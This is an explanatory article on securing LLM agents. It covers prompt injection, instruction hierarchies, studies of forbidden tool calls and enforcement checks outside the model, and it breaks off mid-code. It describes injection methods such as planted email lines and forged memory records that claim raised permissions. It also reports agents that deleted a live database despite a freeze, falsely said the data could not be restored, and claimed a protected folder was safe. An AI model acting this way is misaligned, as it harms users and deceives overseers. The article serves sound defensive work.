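# Three Common Security Mistakes in LLM Applications: Prompt Instructions as Controls, Guardrail Classifiers Alone, and One-Time Threat Modelling

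## How an LLM application works and where its security can be enforced

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output, often to take actions such as changing a record, filing a ticket or paying someone. Developers call the application an agent when the model chooses which actions to take and in what order. Companies now use agents for work such as customer support, where strangers write the text sent to the model and the agent's actions cost money.

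Developers who secure LLM applications tend to make three mistakes: they write a rule into the model's instructions and treat it as enforced, they rely on a second model alone to catch attacks, or they analyse the threats only once. Understanding why these are mistakes requires knowing what happens between an incoming message and an action.

### The path of one request

A shop might have a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $100 and sends replies. A customer named Maria writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

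The shop's software first assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions: be polite, look up the order before answering, and refund no more than $100. The user's text follows. In a chatbot, a person types this text, but the shop's agent runs unattended, so the software inserts a fixed line telling the model to handle the email that follows. The software then adds Maria's email and any other content it retrieves, such as the returns policy from the shop's website. It also adds a description of each tool (a function the model may request), including the tool's name and arguments.

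The system prompt, the user's text and the tool results become one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Model providers generally mark where each part begins and ends, and train their models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are also tokens, and they go through the same computation as the text they mark.

The model now produces its output, token by token. Suppose the output is a tool call, a structured request to look up order 1047. So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened in the shop. Ordinary code then reads the request, queries the order database and appends the result to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer input. Its next output might be a call to refund $40, and the one after that a call to send Maria an apology. The shop's code carries out each call using the shop's credentials, and it can reject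 any of them.

A developer can put a check at any of these places:

| Where the check sits | What it examines or uses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before text enters the sequence | Emails, web pages, documents | Keep a suspicious text away from the model |
| Inside the sequence | The system prompt, markings around outside text | Make some outputs more likely and others less |
| Between the model's output and the tool | The name and arguments of each tool call | Refuse the call |
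| Inside the tool or the system behind it | Credentials, account limits, database permissions | Refuse the call, whichever program made it |
| Between the tool's result and the next round | Order records, search results | Remove text or data |
| Before a reply leaves | The finished message | Hold it back |
| After the action | Logs of inputs, outputs and calls | Raise an alarm, and reverse what is still reversible |

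An enforcement point is code outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call. In the shop, sending a reply is itself a tool call, so one enforcement point can cover both the refund and the email. In a plain chatbot, the reply goes straight to the screen unless the developer adds a check in between. The check inside the sequence can influence what the model produces, but it is the only one in the table that cannot refuse anything.

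### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone supplies text as data and the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model themselves. If the shop opened a chat window on its website, a visitor could type a request that contradicts the system prompt, and the model might comply. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the application reads. For example, Maria's email could end with a line asking any software that processes it to close its reply with a fact about penguins. If the apology for the kettle then ended with one, a customer would have changed the agent's behaviour by writing to its mailbox.

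That does the shop no harm, but an attacker could try to use the same mechanism to trigger a refund, without needing an account or password. Any text that an attacker could have written is untrusted content, which for the shop includes every incoming email, even the honest ones. The developer cannot tell the model to ignore all requests in emails, because the agent's job is to answer them. The shop wants the model to act on Maria's request for her $40 and ignore the line about penguins, although both are in the same message from the same sender.

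### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem long before language models. Most applications query databases in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's form input directly into a query, the visitor can change the command by typing fragments of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database fixes the command's structure before the text is filled in. The database then treats the text as a value and never runs it, whatever characters it contains.

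The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database processes instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model does not distinguish between them and only predicts the next token. Researchers have tried to detect injections, to train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, and to mark the data as data. David C regards all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks some are worth using because they make an attack less likely to succeed, but he warns against any product whose seller claims that it stops prompt injection.

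David C also compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where a computer company kept its billing records. A user without that permission gave the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Programmers can fix that kind of deputy, for instance by having the compiler open the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The shop's agent has the authority to issue refunds and the sender of an email does not, yet no known fix guarantees that the email's wording won't get the agent to issue one.

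The argument is based on how models work and includes no measurements of how often attacks succeed. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection properly. He argues that no present technique rules it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection, so better training could make successful attacks rare without contradicting him. Practitioners have come to agree with him on this point. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM security risks, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years earlier the community had thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection and largely avoidable with care, an assumption he now calls false.

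If some risk always remains, the size of the possible damage matters as much as its likelihood. David C suggests estimating the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could look up any customer's order, send its contents to any address under the shop's name, and repeatedly claim $100 refunds. He therefore wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request, and to limit what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

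### How prompt injection ranks among the risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the list that Wilson founded, a Top 10 of security risks for LLM applications. Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' votes. For the edition released on 3 August, OWASP (2026) also used a record of past incidents.

The OWASP project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then built classifiers to sort them, as Wilson explained to ReversingLabs. It excluded 1,075 incidents, about 14%, because they lacked enough detail, which left 6,639. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) then classified each incident against a taxonomy of 20 risks and ranked the risks using a statistical model that allows for errors in the labels. In the final list,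 the practitioners' vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project leads chose this split so that one noisy year of data could shift an entry without overturning the practitioners' judgement.

Prompt injection kept first place in the OWASP top ten because of the vote, so its rank is best read as the considered opinion of people who defend these systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, citing the OWASP document, reported that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if few attackers tried, or if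 the people who file reports recorded the outcome, such as a leaked customer record, and never traced it back to the email that caused it.

The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than its task needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and here the vote matches the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine lists its main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The shop's agent would have excessive functionality if it had a tool for deleting orders, excessive permissions if its database account could read the payroll, and excessive autonomy if it could pay out large sums without anyone's approval. However, the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* finds that the overall match between the vote and the data is weak.

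Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that someone or something acts on, shows the opposite pattern to prompt injection. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it moved from ninth place to seventh. This affects where checks belong, because a model can request the wrong refund even without an attacker. Code that compares the requested amount with the order catches both invented and injected amounts, without having to tell them apart.

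The project leads reach a similar conclusion to David C's. Help Net Security reports that they advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. In OWASP's announcement of September 2026, Wilson asked for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

### What makes a control enforceable

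Computer security has had a test for this since 1972, when James P. Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the mechanism that decides whether a program may access a given resource. It must meet three conditions: every request passes through it, no one it constrains can alter it, and it is small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

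Suppose the shop's developer enforces the $100 limit in the code that issues refunds, by rejecting any larger amount. If that code is the only route to the payment service, the limit applies to every refund, whatever the model produces. An email cannot change the limit, because the email's text goes into the model's input and the model has no permission to edit the code. A colleague can read the check in a minute and test it with $99, $100 and $101. An enforcing control guarantees only the rule as written, though. This one limits each refund separately, so it would allow ten refunds of $100 in a row.

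The same limit is weaker when written as a sentence in the system prompt. The model processes that sentence on every run, but the attacker's text is in the same sequence and can affect how much weight the model gives it. Nobody can fully verify that the limit holds either, because that would require knowing how the model responds to every email a person could write.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software firm Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but fears that security teams will respond by stacking approval steps and policy engines in front of the agent. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour arises afresh on each run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. He has a point about questions that no clear rule can settle, such as whether Maria's kettle was really cracked. But an enforcement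 point does not have to predict behaviour. It checks each call when the model requests it, and a $400 refund is over the limit however the model arrived at that amount. Feedback only helps after the first failure, which may be acceptable for a refund but not for a leaked address book.

### Three anti-patterns

In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a common solution to a recurring problem that looks sensible but works badly, even though a better solution is known. The three mistakes fit this definition because each starts with a useful practice. System prompts shape behaviour, classifiers catch attacks, and a threat model written before launch is better than none.

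- Prompt instructions as controls: a developer writes a rule into the system prompt and counts it as enforced. The model usually follows the rule, and when it does not, no code stands ready to refuse the action.
- Guardrail classifiers alone: a team relies on a guardrail classifier, a model that scores inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe, as its only defence. The classifier misses some attacks, and in some applications even a correct verdict has no power to stop the action.
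- One-time threat modelling: before launch, a team records what the system protects, from whom, under which assumptions and by which controls, and then files the record away. The developers go on to add tools, data sources and newer models, until the record describes an application that no longer exists.

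## Why instructions in a prompt do not enforce a rule

The shop's system prompt includes an instruction to refund no more than $100. A developer who tests the agent with a dozen emails will probably see it keep to that limit every time. This shows only that violations are uncommon among emails like those, not that the agent will always follow the rule. An attacker will send different emails, and the instruction's effect can vary from one email to another.

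### How training makes a model follow instructions

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. After this training, the sentence about $100 makes a call for a $400 refund much less probable, but not impossible.

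Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave untrusted text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. As a remedy, they trained a model at OpenAI to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's text and then tool results.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. Where the instructions agreed, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. Where a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the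 system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests more often.

A model may learn a similar ranking by accident from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that responses in chat logs and records of agents' work almost always obey the system prompt, so a model trained on them will also learn to give the system prompt more weight.

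OpenAI has since stated the ranking more exactly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system (for OpenAI's own rules), developer, user and tool. The shop's system prompt would count as a developer message. Let B be the set of responses that the higher ranks permit, and C the set that satisfies the next rank's instructions. The model should then go down the ranks and update B as follows:

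- If B and C have any responses in common, B becomes B ∩ C, the responses in both.
- If they have none in common, B stays as it was, and the model ignores the lower instruction.

Suppose the shop's prompt permits only refunds of up to $100. If Maria emails to ask for a reply in French, her request is compatible with the prompt, and the agent should reply in French. If she demands $400, her demand conflicts with the prompt, and the agent should ignore it. But a false refund claim for a $90 kettle is within the limit, so there is no conflict between instructions for the ranking to resolve.

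Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this policy using a second model as an attacker. The attacker wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule, tested it on the current version of the model, and revised it based on the result. A short program then graded the responses to the final message. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranked rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

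The gains were uneven. On one of OpenAI's internal sets of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but on conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 86%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. These attackers broke the rule in 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, a large improvement that still left them succeeding in about one task in nine.

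Other researchers are refining the ranking itself:

- *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make the model reason about how the user's prompt relates to the system prompt before it answers.
- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) works with five ranks, which means ten pairs of ranks that the model must order correctly.
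- *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods take an instruction's rank from a few fixed role labels. In the shop, a note from the manager and an email from a stranger could both arrive as tool results and so have the same rank.
- Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish a task's goal from the constraints on it. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no examples in which two goals conflict, and that adding such examples improved two small open models on real-world tasks.

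The last finding shows a general difficulty with training models on the kinds of conflict developers have thought of. In 2026, researchers were still finding kinds that the training sets had left out.

Even a model trained to rank instructions can fail when they conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give more weight to the lower-ranked request than to the system's rule, and so follow an unsafe request. Attackers can also disguise the rank of a text, as in attacks cited in *When Context Gets Root*, where tool results imitate the markings of a more privileged role.

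### When the forbidden tool suits the task best

A model can break a rule because the rule stands in the way of the task. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this with agents that had access to more tools than their role allowed. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub. The registry used the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents discover and call tools. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks in which the best tool for the request was one the agent had no permission to use. For example, an analytics agent might be asked to pay a refund.

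The tasks came in four groups of 50. One group named the forbidden operation openly, and another only implied it. In a third, the requester claimed a senior position and ordered the agent to override its restrictions. In the fourth, a harmless request led up to the forbidden one. For each task, the model had to pick one tool from a list of between 71 and 182. Uppala ran the tasks first with no guidance about permissions and then with a system prompt that listed every authorised tool by name and forbade all others.

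| Model | Forbidden calls, no guidance | Forbidden calls, explicit allowlist | 95% confidence interval with the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 30.5–43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 1.8–7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 7.4–16.9% |

The column without guidance is a baseline, since nobody had told those models which tools were off limits. (The paper's abstract wrongly attributes these figures to models that had been told.) The allowlist column shows how well a written rule works, which depends heavily on the model. The same wording removed 94% of Llama's forbidden calls and 24% of Qwen's. On the 50 tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen made forbidden calls slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%), but the difference is only three tasks.

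Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, it made the forbidden call in 96% of the tasks that claimed a senior position. With the allowlist, it did so in 22% of them, compared with 12% of open requests. Uppala suggests that training rewards a model for completing tasks and deferring to people in charge, and that both habits compete with the allowlist. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

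The percentages are not reliable estimates for other systems. Two of the three models are small open ones released in 2024, and Haiku 4.5 is the smallest model in its family. Uppala used a single prompt template, so better wording might have improved the results. He also forced the models to call a tool, even when they would normally have declined or asked a question, although they could still choose an authorised tool that did not fit the request.

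Uppala also tested the models without forcing them to call a tool, giving each one 100 other requests that its authorised tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's 11.5% may therefore be higher than its rate in an application that lets it decline. Llama's 4.0% is harder to interpret, because a model that nearly always calls a tool may do better or worse on other kinds of request.

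Even allowing for these objections, no model reached zero, and the rate varied ninefold between models given the same wording. A developer who switches models therefore cannot assume that a written rule will work as well as before. Uppala's solution is a proxy that removes forbidden tools before the model sees them.

### Claimed authority, and what counts as a violation

A model cannot verify a claim of authority in an email or a stored note from the text alone. Leong (2026) studied such claims on a larger scale in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The October 2026 version also shows how much a measured rate depends on how a violation is defined.

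Leong's agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Its stored memory contained a record that a certain project folder must be preserved, and a forged record with a claim of authority and a call for a clean-up. Leong wrote the forged record in 50 ways and ran each version ten times on each of 29 model endpoints, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The backend was simulated, so no real files were deleted.

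The agent broke the rule in an average of 1.21% of these trials under the scoring method fixed in advance, which counted a deletion only if the call named the protected folder. But none of the forged records named a folder, so the model had to choose one, and it usually chose the protected folder's parent. Deleting the parent would normally delete the protected folder too. When Leong also counted those calls, the average rose to 12.9%, and counting every deletion call raised it to 20.2%.

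The middle figure seems the most useful to a defender because it is closest to the number of times the protected files would have been lost. However, Leong acknowledges choosing it after seeing the data, and an earlier version of the paper gave only the lowest figure. Two other models read the responses in which the agent had deleted a parent folder. In 62% of them, the agent reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected folder was safe, which would have misled anyone who relied on its account.

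The prompt in this experiment did not forbid deletion, and the rule to preserve the folder was only a record in memory, so these rates do not measure disobedience to a system prompt. When Leong tested 15 models with a prompt that granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, the agents made the forbidden call in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.76%. Twelve models never made it, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 trials. This test also used new forged records, so the stricter prompt may not be the only reason the rate was lower.

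A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of claimed authority. Three models received a system prompt limiting them to read-only access and a user's deletion request, and only the memory record varied. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models made a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials. They made none when an equally long record gave a practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no record. The effect was again concentrated in one model. GPT-4.1-mini made the call in all 50 of its trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

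Leong also asked models to analyse the forged record before acting, which is common prompting advice. Without this instruction, GPT-4.1-mini deleted in all 150 trials. With one version of it, the model deleted in six. With a longer version, which ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it deleted in all 150 again. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear, but both were reasonable attempts to make the agent more careful, and a developer could easily have written the longer one.

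Leong selected the models by availability and used harmless files, so the averages describe only the models he tested. His conclusion does not depend on a precise average. He argues that if a limit must hold whatever the model does, something outside the model has to enforce it, and he tests a reference monitor for that purpose.

### Rules lost in long contexts

A rule can also lose its effect when no one is trying to break it. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) that models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted away from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. They attribute part of this drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, because the system prompt receives a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. Those models are several generations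 old, and newer ones may follow their system prompts for longer.

Long rules make the problem worse. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would take up about 25,000 tokens in every request. A developer would also have to keep that list correct for every role.

In agents that run for a long time, a rule can disappear from the model's input. A model can only process a limited number of tokens, so the software around it often replaces the older part of the input with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, posted on X that she had told her agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting them without asking. By her account, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. Training the model to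 follow instructions more reliably would not have helped after that, because the rule was gone.

### Injection rates and repeated attempts

Some developers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in a system card, the document that describes how they tested a model. These rates are falling quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an indirect injection benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 card. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15 attempts. With up to 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

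Attack success rates also differ between settings. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers do not choose their methods at random.

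Comparing developers is harder because they don't publish the same measurements. A VentureBeat survey of documents available in spring 2026 found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of setting and showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark.

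The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 25 independent attempts is 1 − 0.96^25, or about 64%. The formula does not apply to Uppala's 4.0% for Llama, which is the share of tasks that failed. He set the models to choose the most probable output each time, so repeated runs would mostly fail on the same eight of the 200 tasks.

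Real attempts fall between these two extremes. The table below compares published rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
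| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so the later attempts are mostly on the hard ones, where the chance of success is well below average. Results from the paid attackers in Guo and colleagues' study show the same pattern. The attackers succeeded in 0.4% of their attempts on the trained model and made an average of 52 attempts per task. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 19% of tasks, but they succeeded in 11.7%.

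Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the success rate of an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack in response to it.

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 injected emails reached agents like the shop's, with an average success rate of 0.2%, about 20 would be expected to succeed. Most real attacks are probably weaker than those in a benchmark, so the true number might be lower. Whether 20 is acceptable depends on how much harm each success does, and a $40 refund does less harm than a leaked customer database.

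### Secrets and permission rules in the system prompt

Some developers also put a password that a tool needs, or a description of users' permissions, in the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against both and states that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

Putting a password in the prompt is the simpler mistake. The model processes it on every run, and an attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions can then use the password directly, without going through the agent. Training makes such leaks rarer. On TensorTrust, a set of attacks collected from an online game, the model trained by Guo and colleagues followed the developer's rule 91% of the time, up from 76%. But an attacker needs only one success in the remaining 9%, because a leaked password works until someone changes it.

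OWASP gives an example of a permission rule in a prompt: a bank's chatbot is told that the transaction limit is $5,000 a day. OWASP argues that the fault lies in leaving the authorisation check to the model, rather than in letting a customer find out the limit. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the bank's payment system refuses transactions above it. If the limit is only in the prompt, keeping it confidential does not help much, because an attacker can work out most such rules by sending requests and observing the replies.

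OWASP broadened this entry and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure in the 2026 edition of its Top 10. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists it eighth. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, the entry now covers everything the application adds to the model's input without showing it to the user, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions. Tool descriptions can help an attacker even when they contain no password, because they reveal which tools exist and which arguments each one takes. In the shop's case, an attacker who knew the refund tool's name and arguments could write a more precise injection.

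The shop can therefore mention the $100 limit in its prompt, as long as the payment code enforces it. The payment service's password belongs in the code that makes the call, which the model never sees.

### The Replit database deletion

A written rule can fail and cause serious damage even when there is no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent in writing that there was a code freeze and that it must not make any more changes without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

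When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. News reports repeated the phrase widely, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is more generated text and does not establish the cause. The deletion was possible because the agent had working credentials for the live database and the freeze existed only as text in its input.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could not reach its live data. It also started work on separate environments for testing changes and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Masad said customers could already restore a project from backups. These measures limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes reversible, even if the agent does not follow the freeze.

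Chen and colleagues open their paper with a larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They use it to illustrate why models should follow lower-ranked instructions only when these do not conflict with higher-ranked ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The incident is less direct evidence about written rules than the Replit case, where the agent violated a prohibition the user had stated himself. But it shows why conflicts between goals matter, since the agents seem to have pursued the score at the expense of what their operators wanted.

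### What prompts do well

Prompts are still useful for security. Uppala's allowlist, which only added some text to the prompt, cut Llama's forbidden calls from 66% to 4%. Anthropic reports that on its claude.ai service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that training and prompting reinforce each other. With a safety policy in the system prompt, their training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. A developer who leaves a rule out of the prompt because prompts are unreliable will get more bad tool calls.

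Reducing bad calls is useful even when code would refuse them, because each refused call can delay a reply or confuse a customer. The shop's limit also cannot catch false claims for less than $100, so the outcome of those claims depends on how well the model judges the email. A better model and a clearer prompt are the main ways to improve that judgement.

Prompts are also the right tool for requirements that have no exact rule for code to check, such as being polite or asking a sensible question before offering a refund. Clear instructions may also help with ordinary work. In Uppala's tests on 140 harmless requests, all three models completed more tasks with the allowlist in the prompt than without it, but the differences were one to four percentage points and could be due to chance.

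The shop should therefore put its $100 limit in both the prompt and the refund code. The limit in the prompt keeps the agent from promising a customer $400 that the shop will not pay, and the limit in the code stops the payment if the agent requests $400 anyway.

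## Checking permissions outside the model

The $100 limit in the refund code is the simplest kind of enforcement point because it checks only one argument of one tool. Most of the rules a shop needs depend on more information. For example, whether to refund order 1047 depends on who is asking, who placed the order and how much the shop has already refunded. The enforcement point has to get these facts from somewhere other than the model, because an attacker's email can influence anything the model writes.

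### The path of a call through an enforcement point

Suppose the model has read Maria's email and requests a refund of $40 on order 1047. The enforcement point then works through these steps:

1. It receives the tool call, which is still only a proposal.
2. It establishes on whose behalf the agent is acting. Here that is the customer whose account matches the verified sender of the email.
3. It looks up the policy that applies to this agent and this customer.
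4. It compares the tool and each argument with the policy, and fetches any other facts it needs from the shop's own database.
5. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until someone outside the agent decides.
6. It records the request, the decision and the rule that determined it.

Developers often skip the second step because the agent already has a valid password for the payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that party may do this particular thing. The password can show that the request came from the shop's agent, but not whether Maria is entitled to $40. The reviewers therefore want an authorisation decision at every tool call instead of a broad permission granted when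 the agent starts.

The customer's identity must also reach the enforcement point by a route the model cannot write to. If the refund tool took the customer's name as an argument, an email could cause the model to enter someone else's. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles the same problem with the agent's identity. The platform attaches that identity to each call, outside the arguments, so an agent cannot choose a more permissive policy for itself. The system refuses the call if it cannot establish the identity or the policy.

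Designers disagree about how much to tell the model after a refusal. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) returns the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments, so that the agent can finish the legitimate part of its task. Millstone and colleagues return only a failure with no explanation, since a detailed reason could reveal the policy to an attacker. The shop's refund limit does not need to be secret, so the explanation is probably worth giving.

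### Filtering the tool list and checking each call

Uppala, whose tests of written allowlists appear above, built a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools that enforces permissions both before and after the model chooses a tool. Each agent has a signed token with its role, each tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and a policy file lists the labels each role may use. When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted label, so an analytics agent's list doesn't include the refund tool.

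The proxy checks the label again when the agent calls a tool, and can refuse the call. This check is necessary because a model can name a tool that was not on its list, either by mistake or because the name appeared in an injected email. If a developer only hid the refund tool, a call that named it would still work. Filtering the list also helps because it shortens the model's input and removes some opportunities for error.

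Uppala timed 1,000 requests for the tool list. The median processing time was 1.52 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took no more than 4.43 milliseconds. The paper's claim of less than 2 milliseconds per request is therefore true only of the median. The measurements come from a single machine and leave out network delays and heavy traffic. They also don't show how long the call-time check takes. Even so, Uppala puts a typical model response at between 500 milliseconds and 30 seconds, so a proxy several times slower would add little.

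With the proxy in place, all three models made forbidden calls in 0% of the 200 tasks. This rate is not directly comparable to the 4% to 37% that Uppala measured with written allowlists, because the proxy had removed the forbidden tools and the test counted which tool the model picked from the remaining list. A program that picked tools at random would also have scored 0%, and the paper calls the rate zero "by construction".

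An experiment could still have found errors in the proxy, such as a mislabelled tool or an expired token that it accepts, but the 200 tasks did not test for them. The guarantee also holds only if nobody has stolen the token-signing key or tampered with the tool registry. It does not cover an agent that hands its work to a second agent with wider permissions.

The effect on harmless work was mixed. On 140 requests that the agents were allowed to fulfil, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 77.9% with the written allowlist and 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 60.7% with the allowlist to 48.6% with the proxy. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so the difference comes from how each model behaves when it sees a shorter list.

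Labels are too coarse to solve the shop's problem. Its support agent needs the refund tool, so the filter can't remove it, and protection then depends on checking the arguments in each call to it.

### The refund rule as a policy

The sentence "refund no more than $100" becomes a short program, which the shop runs each time the agent requests a refund:

```
on request refund(order_id, amount):

    customer = account matching the verified sender of this email
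    order    = record for order_id in the shop's database

    refuse if customer or order is missing
    refuse if order.customer is not customer
    refuse if amount <= 0 or amount > 100
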